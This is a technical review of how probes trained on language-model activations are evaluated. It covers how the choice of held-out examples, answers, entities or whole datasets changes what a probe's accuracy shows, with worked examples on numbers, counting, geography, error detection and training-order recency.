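Researchers in image recognition have known about this problem for years. In zero-shot learning, a classifier has to use descriptions to recognize kinds of objects it had no training images of. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested five such methods on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, with each kind described by 85 attributes. The classifiers trained on images of 40 kinds and had only the attributes for the other ten.

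One method identified the ten new kinds of animal with 70.1% accuracy when it could choose only among those ten. When the 40 familiar kinds were also possible answers, its accuracy on the same photographs fell to 0.3%. Its accuracy on the familiar kinds was 67.3% whether or not the new kinds were possible answers. The other four methods scored between 0.4% and 9.5% on the new kinds when all 50 were possible answers. Chao and colleagues explain that the classifiers for familiar animals were never trained with photographs of the new ones as negative examples, so they tend to give those photographs scores that are too high.

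This closely parallels the word probe, where each unseen token also has a kind of description in its row of the unembedding. The classifier could distinguish the new animals from each other quite well, so its accuracy of 0.3% does not mean that it had no information about them.

Chao and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting a constant γ from the score of every familiar class, which they call calibrated stacking. A larger γ improves accuracy on new classes and lowers it on familiar ones, so they measured the area under the curve that relates the two accuracies, where 1 is perfect. Calibrated stacking scored 0.568 with the method above. Two alternatives first decide whether a photograph shows something new, then choose among only the new or only the familiar classes. They scored 0.420 and 0.378. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) also describes temperature scaling,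 which makes a classifier less confident about familiar classes and more confident about new ones. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning The Seen and Unseen* (2020) addresses the bias during training by considering both groups of classes together.

Training can even suppress answers that a network used to get right. In federated learning, several devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and then combine the results. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) describes copies of a ten-class image classifier that were trained on local data with some classes missing. The copies all had the same accuracy beforehand, but afterward their accuracy on the missing classes was almost zero. Because training changed the whole network, some of this drop may come from damage to its internal features, which cannot happen to a frozen language model.

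Researchers could apply a similar correction to the word probe by restricting its choice to the held-out tokens, or by subtracting a constant from the scores of the training tokens, and then compare the result with chance among the held-out tokens. A result well above chance would mean that the probe had learned something general, which its bias toward training answers had hidden. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

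No correction of this kind can make the softmax probe work for counting. Even if it had to choose among only the 20 held-out lengths, it would be right 5% of the time on average, because nothing in training distinguishes their rows. Preventing the downward push wouldn't be enough either. *MAP* (2024), another study of federated learning, scales down the push on missing classes. At the strongest setting, the weights for those classes stay at their starting values unless there is weight decay. In a probe, the rows for unseen lengths would then keep their random starting values, which contain no information about length.

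### What the zero implies

In the counting task, the 0% score on held-out answers is not evidence about Llama 3, because we would expect the probe to score zero whether or not the activations encoded length. The score also isn't evidence of memorization, because a probe that had found a single direction for length would fail on held-out answers just as completely as one that had stored 80 unrelated patterns.

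The result on words is stronger evidence because the probe could have succeeded. It suggests that this probe, trained this way, did not learn a general method of turning activations into words. It doesn't show that the information was missing, because a bias toward training answers, overfitting or an unsuitable layer could each have kept the probe from finding it.

Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless right to distrust the random split, because a high score on it does not show that a softmax probe has decoded a general concept of length. Their prompting and fine-tuning results are unaffected because they do not depend on the probes.

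Their broader conclusion, that probing cannot test a model's understanding on an answer-disjoint split, is too strong. It holds for probes with separate weights for each answer, but the regression in the three-answer example is also a linear probe and predicts the unseen answer exactly. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) ruled out "naive classifier implementations" because these cannot give answers missing from their training data, and chose probes that can.

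## Probes that can give answers they were never trained on

A probe can give an unseen answer if training on other answers also determines the weights for that one. This can work for numbers because they follow a pattern that a probe can use. Kadlčík and colleagues studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, whose vocabularies have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, its input embedding. A model has only one embedding for each of these integers, so a probe trained on the embedding for 43 can't be tested on another example of 43, and every test number has to be an unseen answer.

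### Building the weights for an unseen number

Two of their four probes are regressions. Each outputs a single number, which Kadlčík and colleagues round to the nearest integer:

linear: a · x + b

logarithmic: exp(a · x + b) − 1

Here x is the embedding, a is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe uses the same weights for every number, so training on 42 and 44 also affects the prediction for 43. The logarithmic version suits a model that spaces numbers by ratio, with 10 and 20 about as far apart as 100 and 200.

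The other two probes are classifiers. They give each number its own score, as a softmax probe does, but they calculate the weights for each number from a fixed code:

score of k = (W_out cₖ) · (W_in x)

Here cₖ is the code for the number k. W_in reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, and W_out converts the code to the same length. Training adjusts only these two matrices, which all the answers share.

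In the binary probe, the code is the number written in binary. For 43 this is 101011, or 32 + 8 + 2 + 1, so the probe adds up the learned vectors for the four digits that are 1. Training on 42 (32 + 8 + 2) and 41 (32 + 8 + 1) adjusts all four vectors, even if 43 never appears in the training data.

The sinusoidal probe uses sine and cosine waves of many frequencies as its code, because earlier studies had found wave patterns in number embeddings. Suppose an embedding for the number n contains cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for several periods T. A linear probe can then give each candidate k the score

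Σ cos(2π(n − k)/T)

This is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, because the cosine of a difference equals cos(2πn/T)cos(2πk/T) + sin(2πn/T)sin(2πk/T). With periods of 10 and 100, the embedding for 43 would give these scores:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 42 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

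The short wave separates 43 from 42 but not from 53, while the long wave separates 43 from 53 but not from 42. Together they pick out 43 by a clear margin. The argument about swapping the names of two unseen answers doesn't apply to this probe, because 42 and 43 have different codes before training starts.

### Accuracy on numbers missing from training

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 parts and tested on each part in turn. During training, the classifiers chose only among the training numbers, so training did not lower the scores of the held-out numbers. In the test, the classifiers had to choose among all 1,000.

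For nearly every model, accuracy was close to perfect, and the sinusoidal probe was consistently the best of the four. On the smallest Llama 3 model, which has about 1 billion parameters, that probe got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the wave pattern better, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

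Two of the four misread numbers are the ends of the range, which have a neighbor on only one side. Most of the other test numbers are easier because both of their neighbors are in the training set, which happens about 90% of the time when a random twentieth of the numbers is held out. Holding out a whole range, such as 400 to 499, would be a harder test.

The probes also passed two checks. They scored zero on random vectors, and again when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers. The shuffling check is much more informative here than it would be for a softmax probe on a random split, because shuffling makes a probe that relies on the order of the numbers fail but doesn't change the softmax probe's score.

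The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. The sinusoidal probe failed on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it evidently represents numbers well enough to add them, in some form that the probe doesn't fit. A probe that assumes a structure can therefore fail because the assumption is wrong.

Input embeddings are a narrow test, since the model has not yet processed anything. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested probes on activations at every layer of six models. The numbers came from ordinary text, such as recipes, medical classifications and math problems. No number occurred in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They used the earlier sinusoidal probe and a new one that learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. Both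 probes were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% in most. The weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers.

In one Llama model, probes trained on bare arithmetic prompts did poorly on real sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. So a probe can correctly decode numbers it wasn't trained on and still depend on the kind of text around them.

The new probe also worked on very short ordered lists. Štefánik and colleagues trained it on six days of the week and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each day. It got six of the seven days right in all six models, and 11 of the 12 months. It always missed the first item, Monday or January, and when they reversed the lists it missed Sunday and December instead. They suspect the probe's design makes it fail at zero. These are the best scores for each model, so they slightly overstate how well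 the probe works.

### Sizes and digits

Earlier probes had given less favorable results. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained a regression to predict the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits from the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral. The predictions correlated very well with the true values, but at every layer, fewer than half were within 1% of the true number.

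Both results can hold because the numbers cover a wide range. On this dataset, an R² of 0.999 would still allow a typical error of about 20%. The probe could estimate a number's rough size but couldn't distinguish 5,000 from 5,500. High R² values are also common in work on counting, but they are little evidence that a probe can decode exact answers unless the spread of the answers is also known.

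Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, got exact values by reading one digit at a time. For each digit position, they trained a linear map from the activation to a point on a circle, with the ten digits evenly spaced around it:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The angle of the predicted point gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Placing all 2,000 numbers around a single circle gave less than 1% accuracy, which is not surprising, because neighboring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart.

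Because numbers are split into digits, an answer can be unseen as a whole even though each of its digits appeared in training. For example, 375 may be missing from training, but many training numbers have a 3 in the hundreds place, a 7 in the tens or a 5 in the units. Three ordinary ten-way classifiers, one per digit, could therefore also have produced 375. This is a legitimate solution for numbers, but it would not help with an answer that has no parts that appeared in training.

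### Places and dates

Places and dates can be expressed as numbers, so regression suits them as well. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of people, works and headlines. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Garg later compared these probes' scores with a text-only floor.

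On a random split, nearly every test place has coordinates that never occurred in training, but the training set usually includes other places nearby. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also held out whole blocks, such as one country or one century, and tested the probes on the held-out block.

The experiment was meant to rule out the possibility that Llama 2 has a separate direction for membership of each country and no map at all. In that case, a latitude probe could give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Italy direction a weight of 42, and it would place every French town at about the right latitude. The geography would come entirely from the training labels. But if France were missing from training, nothing would lead the probe to give the France direction any weight, and it would place French towns near the average of the training places.

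They measured proximity error, which for each place is the fraction of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5. The table shows results for the largest Llama 2 model, and the last column gives the share of the probe's advantage over chance that remained on missing blocks.

| Dataset | Missing block | Error with block in training | Error with block missing | Advantage kept |
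|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 99% |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 96% |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 94% |

The probes for dates barely got worse. Those for countries and states got clearly worse but stayed far better than chance, so separate country directions cannot fully explain the results. The probes for New York lost most of their advantage.

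Some blocks are harder than others, though. The historical figures cover 3,000 years, so a missing century is a thirtieth of the range, usually with training data on both sides. New York has only five boroughs, so leaving one out removes a large part of the map. This may explain some of the difference between time and space.

When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for countries left out of the probe's training, they tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that Llama 2 has a map in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorizes how to convert those coordinates into latitude and longitude. The conversion would then fit less well in regions that were missing from training. Another result also supports this interpretation. When they gave the probe only the directions along which the activations varied most, it needed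 far fewer of them to get the order of places and dates right than to get the actual values right.

The paper also acknowledges a stronger version of the objection. Llama 2 could have directions for broader groups that cross borders, such as Europe or the Alps. A probe trained without France could then locate French places reasonably well from what it learned about neighboring countries. Spelling could also help, because place names near a border often look alike. Running the text-only regression on the same held-out blocks would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the model's activations.

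### Answers from the model's own vocabulary

A probe for names and ordinary words, which don't have coordinates, can use the rows of the model's unembedding instead of learning new ones, as the word probe in the Llama 3 experiment did. For such a probe, the choice of training target makes a large difference.

The tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, learns one linear map per layer plus a constant:

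scores = U(A z + c)

U is the unembedding. Štefánik and colleagues explain that training adjusts A and c so that the lens's scores match the model's own last-layer scores. The researcher supplies no correct answers, so the lens cannot memorize them. It can also produce a token that was never a correct answer to the researcher's questions, because it learns from the model's scores for the whole vocabulary.

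The drawback is that the lens learns to imitate the model's output, including its mistakes. If Llama 3 is about to write "infield", a well-trained lens at a late layer should predict "in". The lens could reveal "inf" at an earlier layer only if the activation there already favored that token in a form the lens could detect.

Štefánik and colleagues found that the tuned lens can miss numbers that another kind of probe reads easily. Models split a long number into several tokens, and the activation at the last token also carries information about the earlier ones. In a small Llama model, a sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens reached about 50% at best and recovered nothing from more than two tokens back. This may be because the lens learns to predict what comes next, which gives it little need to preserve information about what came before.

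A linear relation map applies a similar idea to a single kind of fact. For example, it can use one matrix to turn the activation for any country into a vector from which the unembedding can produce the capital. The same matrix applies to every country, so it could in principle give a capital that was missing from its training data, but only if the model represents the relation regularly enough. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues that found linear structure of this kind.

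### Reading a sum the model had to compute

The number probes that work best decode a number that is already written in the text. When a sinusoidal probe identifies 43 from the token "43", it shows how the model represents that token. A row of 43 m's contains no token for the count, so the model has to compute it. A probe's success at decoding written numbers doesn't imply that it can decode such counts.

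When an answer has to be computed, a regression probe can do some of the computing. Suppose an activation holds two numbers from the prompt along separate directions. A linear probe that adds the values along those directions will output the sum, even if the model never added the numbers. It will also do so for sums that were missing from training, so an answer-disjoint split doesn't prevent the problem.

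Zhu and colleagues also trained their regression to predict the model's own answer to an addition problem. The problems used numbers of up to ten digits, so most of the longer sums in the test set would have been new to the probe. The predictions again correlated well with the answers but were rarely precise.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 652 + 185 and probed for the exact first digit of the correct sum. Half of the model's answers in their dataset were wrong. A softmax classifier, a small nonlinear network and a circular probe like Levy and Geva's all reached over 90% accuracy in the late layers. Plain regression did badly, which fits the circular arrangement of digits they found, since a straight line cannot put 9 next to 0.

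They then checked whether the probes were doing the addition. At the fifth layer, nonlinear probes could read each digit of the two inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the first digit of the sum became readable only much later. If the probes were adding the inputs themselves, they should have been able to give that digit earlier. This makes it likely that the model contributed at least part of the result. But every digit the probes had to give also occurred in training, so the experiment does not test unseen answers.

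Multiplication is better evidence, because a weighted sum of two numbers cannot give their product. Štefánik and colleagues read the correct product from activations with over 80% accuracy. They describe keeping test numbers out of the probe's training data when the numbers appeared in sentences, but they don't describe doing the same for products, so some of that accuracy could come from products the probe had already seen.

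### Reading a count

Two studies have tested regression probes on counts missing from training, a test very similar to the one the softmax probe failed on Llama 3.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used 13 lists in which one word occurs 3 to 15 times, with one list for each count. Venkatesh trained a probe to predict the count from 12 of the lists and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each list had been held out once. In Llama 3.2 1B, the predictions for the held-out lists had an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings. The model itself answered 8 when the list had ten words.

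Venkatesh goes too far in concluding that the model represents the count correctly and that a late MLP overwrites it. Each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that reads the position of the last token would predict the count just as well. The logit lens results also don't fit the conclusion neatly, because the leading number just before the MLP that wrote "8" was 12, not 10.

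Dai and Fan ran a larger version with identical items in a row in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They first measured each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it usually counts exactly. The median over 205 models was 50 items. They then trained ridge regressions on six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B, and tested the regressions on counts absent from training.

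Within each model's capacity, R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.999 and the typical error from 0.2 to 3.2 items. After rounding, the best probe for each model gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the type of probe caused the zero in the Llama 3 counting experiment. Dai and Fan did not test the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a regression on its activations might do worse, but it would be unlikely to score zero.

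To separate count from position, they also mixed the items to be counted with others in some sequences, so the count no longer matched the total length. Probes could decode both, along nearly perpendicular directions. The models answered only 10% to 48% of these sequences correctly, at counts they handled easily in a row of only the counted items. In three of the six models, the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

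Two other studies are harder to interpret. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports an R² of up to 0.997 for regressions that predict the number of entities in a prompt from Qwen3-8B's activations. The score was already 0.977 at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, so simple features of the text may account for much of it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that probes could decode how often a letter occurs in a word from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B onward. Words contain few copies of any letter, so a probe's training data can easily cover all the possible answers.

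### Counting characters in a line

Models also count without being told to. To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found that several attention heads together estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, then correct it according to whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

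A linear regression on the activations after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which would be a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. A classifier with a separate row of weights for each of the 150 counts also had a typical error of five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the high R² does not mean the model stores the count along a straight line. When they averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve that lay mostly within six dimensions. A curve lets the model keep neighboring counts apart without very large activations for high counts. Replacing the part of an activation that encoded a count of 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model was using the count they had found.

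Open models seem to track line length less precisely. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the regression on text with lines of 150 characters. The best layer's R² was 0.36 in GPT-2, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. Llama's R² corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters.

The curve may also help explain what Dai and Fan saw beyond each model's counting capacity. They fitted their regression probes to short rows and applied them to longer ones. At lengths up to a quarter beyond capacity, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often. At the earliest layer they tested, the predicted count still rose in five of the models, but by only a third to a half of an item for each item added. At the last layer, the predicted count fell as the rows got longer.

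Dai and Fan take this to mean that only a weak signal of the count survives in the early layers. This is plausible, especially because the models start to fail at the same lengths. But a straight line fitted to one part of a curve will also become inaccurate further along, even if the activations still distinguish every length. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training a probe on some of the longer rows and testing it on the lengths in between.

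## Choosing what to hold out: examples, questions, entities, answers or topics

A validation set differs from the training set only in what the researcher chose to hold out, so a probe can raise its score by using anything else the two sets share. Testing number probes on new numbers and map probes on new countries removed two such similarities. The table compares the most common choices of what to hold out.

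| Held out | What training and validation still share | Memorization this excludes | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | Near-copies, questions, entities, answers, topic | Recalling the exact training example | The probe can label new examples that closely resemble old ones |
| Questions, with all their versions | Entities, answers, topic | Recalling a question from its negation, its rewording or another reply to it | The probe works on new questions about familiar things |
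| Entities | Answers, topic, style of question | Storing a label for each person, place or thing | The probe uses something that different entities have in common |
| Answers | Topic, style of question, sometimes entities | Storing a pattern for each answer | The probe extends to answers it had no examples of |
| Blocks of answers | Topic, style of question, neighboring blocks | Filling gaps from close neighbors on every side | The probe's scale or map continues into a region it had no examples from |
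| Topics or datasets | The property itself and its labels | Learning the habits of one dataset | One probe works in different settings |

These splits can't all be ranked on a single scale from loose to strict, because one may leave in training what another removes. Suppose a dataset has several questions about each person. Holding out the answer "Florence" removes Dante's birthplace from training but may leave questions about his profession, while holding out Dante leaves other people who were born in Florence. A researcher can hold out both people and answers, but this leaves much of the data unused. If a fifth of each is held out, and people and answers are independent, 64% of the examples can be used for training and only 4% for testing. The other 32% have a held-out person or a held-out answer but not both, so they fit in neither set.

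### Pairs with opposite labels

Many probing datasets consist of pairs that differ in one detail and have opposite labels. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B on one such dataset, NQ-Swap. Each question comes with a passage that gives the real answer and an altered passage that gives a false one. The probes had to detect whether the passage conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining.

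When Yen split the 852 activations at random, the layer 8 probe got only 24.4% of the held-out ones right. Keeping both versions of a question on the same side of the split raised this to 56%.

A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 24.4% means this probe had learned something misleading. The two activations in a pair are nearly identical because the question and most of the passage are the same. The training activation with the most influence on the score therefore has the opposite label.

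A simplified calculation shows when this outweighs what the probe has learned about conflict in general. Let each activation have a part e that both versions of a question share, plus a part of length s along a common direction, pointing one way for conflict and the other way for agreement. Suppose that all n training examples have equal weight and that the e parts of different questions are at right angles. If a validation example's partner is in training, its score in favor of the correct label is then proportional to

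n s² − |e|²

Every training example adds s² in favor of the correct label, but the partner also subtracts |e|². With 625 training examples, the probe gives the wrong label whenever e is more than 25 times as long as s. This would explain why the problem appeared at layer 8, where even the clean split gave a score close to chance. At the best layer, accuracy was about 88%.

Researchers probing a Llama 2 model found the same effect with statements about which country a city is in and their negations. They had shuffled the model's weights, so the probes should have had little to learn, yet some scored below 50%. In an online discussion, they traced this to the balance of the data. Suppose there are five true and five false statements about India. If all five true ones and three false ones go into training, the two left for validation are both false. The probe learns that statements about India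 tend to be true and gets both wrong. Keeping each statement and its negation in the same split prevents this, because every pair adds one true and one false statement about the same country.

Related examples raise the score when they share a label and lower it when they have opposite labels. A researcher can at least tell that something is wrong from a score far below chance, but an inflated score looks like a good result. In a dataset with both kinds of related examples, the two errors could partly cancel out.

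### Several versions of one question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an inflated score from Kirin's earlier work. Kirin had built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so many test rows came from the same items as training rows. The later version keeps all rows from a question on the same side of the split.

Random splits inflate some scores much more than others. *Learning to Read Out* uses probes to sort the rows of Pythia-160M's unembedding into 35 categories of token. With a random split, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in training, differing only in capital letters or spaces. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841. But one category, whose score above chance had come entirely from variants of the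 same words, fell to 0.500, which is chance, and the median doesn't show this drop.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured how duplicate texts affected ordinary text classifiers that sorted purchases into categories. The duplicates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training text gained the most, and a fine-tuned language model gained about half as much. Because the gain varies between classifiers, readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount, and someone has to rerun the experiment with a better split.

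Even when no test question appears in the training data, a probe's score can have more than one explanation. Kirin's probes use the activations of Ouro, a language model that runs its layers several times for each token, to predict whether its answer to a logic question will be right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, compared with only 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

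The probe might only have learned to recognize hard questions. Testing it on held-out questions can't rule this out, because the same things make questions hard in both the training and test sets. On 1,164 further questions, simple facts about the question combined with token confidence predicted whether the model would answer correctly about as well as the activations.

Kirin therefore compared correct and wrong answers to the same question to keep difficulty equal. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. This is good evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the probe's success, although 73 pairs leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A fine-tuned language model that read only the same text did about as well, so the activations may contain little information beyond the visible reasoning.

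### People, places and other entities

A dataset can have no repeated questions and still have many questions about the same person. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* using ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists. They compared two ways of detecting a language model's wrong answers. One used a small nonlinear network to read the model's activations, and the other removed influential words from the question and measured how the model's preferences changed. The table gives the AUROC on questions about facts the model appeared to know.

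| Model | Activations, random split | Activations, new people | Word removal, random split | Word removal, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |

On the random split, the activation detector looks about as good as word removal, and on Mistral it looks better. With new people, it is clearly worse on all three models. On the full set of questions, its score fell to between 0.565 and 0.626, not far above chance. Tong and colleagues point out that the testing procedure also differs between the two columns for each method, which may account for some of the gap. But the procedure changed for both methods, and only the activation detector's score fell much.

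Gao and colleagues likewise found that grouping by entity changed how probing methods compared with each other. So a random split can lead researchers to choose the wrong method, even if they treat the scores with caution.

An entity-disjoint split is most informative when the entities' names contain no clues to what the probe must predict. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, arranged this by replacing the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases such as "sjdhf". They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about these people in six stages, with different people in each stage. They then trained linear probes on 80% of the people to tell which of two stages a person came from, and tested the probes on the rest.

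The probes distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. The workshop version of the study, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reports 90% with only two stages. A probe that had memorized which aliases came early would have had to guess on new aliases, since random aliases contain no other clue. The model's activations must therefore differ in some general way between people it learned about early and people it learned about late. Accuracy was much lower for neighboring stages, at 52% for the first and second and 62% for the fifth and sixth.

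The split doesn't show whether that general difference reflects how recently the model saw a person, how often, or how confident it is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated this by changing the training instead of the split. When they trained on one stage's data again at the end, the average activation for its people moved to the "recent" end of the scale. Training for 15 passes over the data instead of five moved it in the same direction. After 30 passes over all the data mixed together, when no stage was more recent than another, probes could still tell the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy. Recency is therefore at best an approximate description of what the probes detect.

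### Facts stored under a name

When a probe fails on new people, the cause may be how the language model learned about them, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and trained small language models from scratch on short biographies. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose employers at random from a list of 263, so nobody could guess a person's employer from their name.

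The models trained on one biography per person learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly. But a probe reading the activation just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Its accuracy reached almost 100% only at the word just before the employer's name. When the models were trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, the probe was nearly 100% accurate before the text had mentioned any fact.

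When the fact was a person's employer, varying the order of the sentences mattered more than varying their wording. Five reworded biographies with the facts in a fixed order gave 5.5%, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 97%. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that when the employer always follows the same four facts, a model can predict it from those facts without connecting it to the name.

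The probes were only nearly linear, because they included a small trained adjustment to the model's input vectors. They could therefore have memorized the employers themselves, but the unshuffled biographies provide an imperfect control. If a probe of this size could store thousands of employers by itself, it should have done so there too, although a probe can memorize more easily from some activations than from others.

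Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out people was 9.7% after pretraining on one biography per person and 96.6% after pretraining on five varied ones. The split and the questions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the models had stored the facts.

### When entities cannot be separated

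Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, wanted to hold out entities, but their data did not allow it. They had Qwen2.5-7B name entries in two cybersecurity catalogs and counted an answer as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. When no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, a linear probe on the activations detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

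That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that read only the identifiers scored 0.983. A made-up identifier is wrong wherever it occurs, and the same ones occurred in answers to many prompts. To keep the same identifier from appearing in both the training and test data, Li and colleagues linked all records that shared a prompt or an identifier. A single cluster contained 99.2% of the records, which left almost none for the other side of the split.

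Li and colleagues then divided the identifiers into five blocks and judged each answer only by the identifiers in the block they were testing. The probe's score fell to 0.832. A baseline combining the text and the model's output probabilities fell much further, from 0.989 to 0.809. Adding the activations to this baseline raised its score by 0.029, compared with only 0.002 on the first split. So the probe scored lower on the new split, but the evidence that the activations contributed something was stronger. Li and colleagues rightly treat the two results as answers to different questions, since the blocks changed the labels as well as the split.

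### Whole datasets

The most demanding split in the table leaves out a whole dataset. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used it to test probes for language proficiency. They ran 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, through seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Linear and nonlinear probes then predicted each writer's level on the standard European scale. They scored the predictions on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count more than small ones.

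| | Random split | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline from text lengths | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On essays from a new collection, the probes did little better than a baseline that used only the length of the essay and the average lengths of its sentences and words. The baseline did worse on new collections too, so part of the probes' fall has nothing to do with the models' activations. The probes' shrinking lead over the baseline is better evidence against them than the fall itself.

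Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language, and that the models do not straightforwardly encode a general level of proficiency. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. Leaving out any of five of the nine collections also left out its language. The labels also came from different sources, since one collection used the average of three raters, another used the level of each student's course, and a third derived levels from crowdsourced comparisons. Nearly all the Italian essays are at two neighboring levels, which makes high agreement harder for any method to achieve. A probe that had found a real scale of proficiency could therefore still have scored lower.

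The amount of training data is probably not the cause, because the random split held out 20% of the essays, and leaving out one collection removes between 3% and 22% of them.

High scores on a new dataset should also be compared with those of random directions. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probes, without further training, to a new task in which Qwen had split biographies containing a false year into separate claims. The probes were used to distinguish claims where Qwen had copied the false year from those where it had restored the true one. At the last layer the AUROC was 0.98, but 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 there, so high scores could easily arise by chance. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probes did significantly better than random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of three ways of drawing those directions.

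Validation scores on the original data did not predict which layers would transfer. With pairs kept together, layer 20 scored 88% on NQ-Swap and layer 28 scored 82%, but layer 20 reached only 0.63 on the new task.

### Why stricter is not always better

A split can test a stronger claim than the one a researcher wants to make. A probe used only to grade essays from one examination needs to work on next year's essay topics, but not on Estonian homework. Holding out an answer is also not always possible. The training-order probes had only two answers, "early" and "late", so holding out one would have left a single label in training and nothing for the probe to learn.

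When a score falls under a stricter split, the cause may be the probe, as it was for the softmax probe on new counts. For example, in *Beyond Row-Level Prediction*, Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent tables of data, and wanted the similarity of two vectors to reflect how much two parts of a table overlapped. Simply averaging a frozen model's activations gave a correlation of 0.04, while training a way to combine the same activations gave between 0.43 and 0.50.

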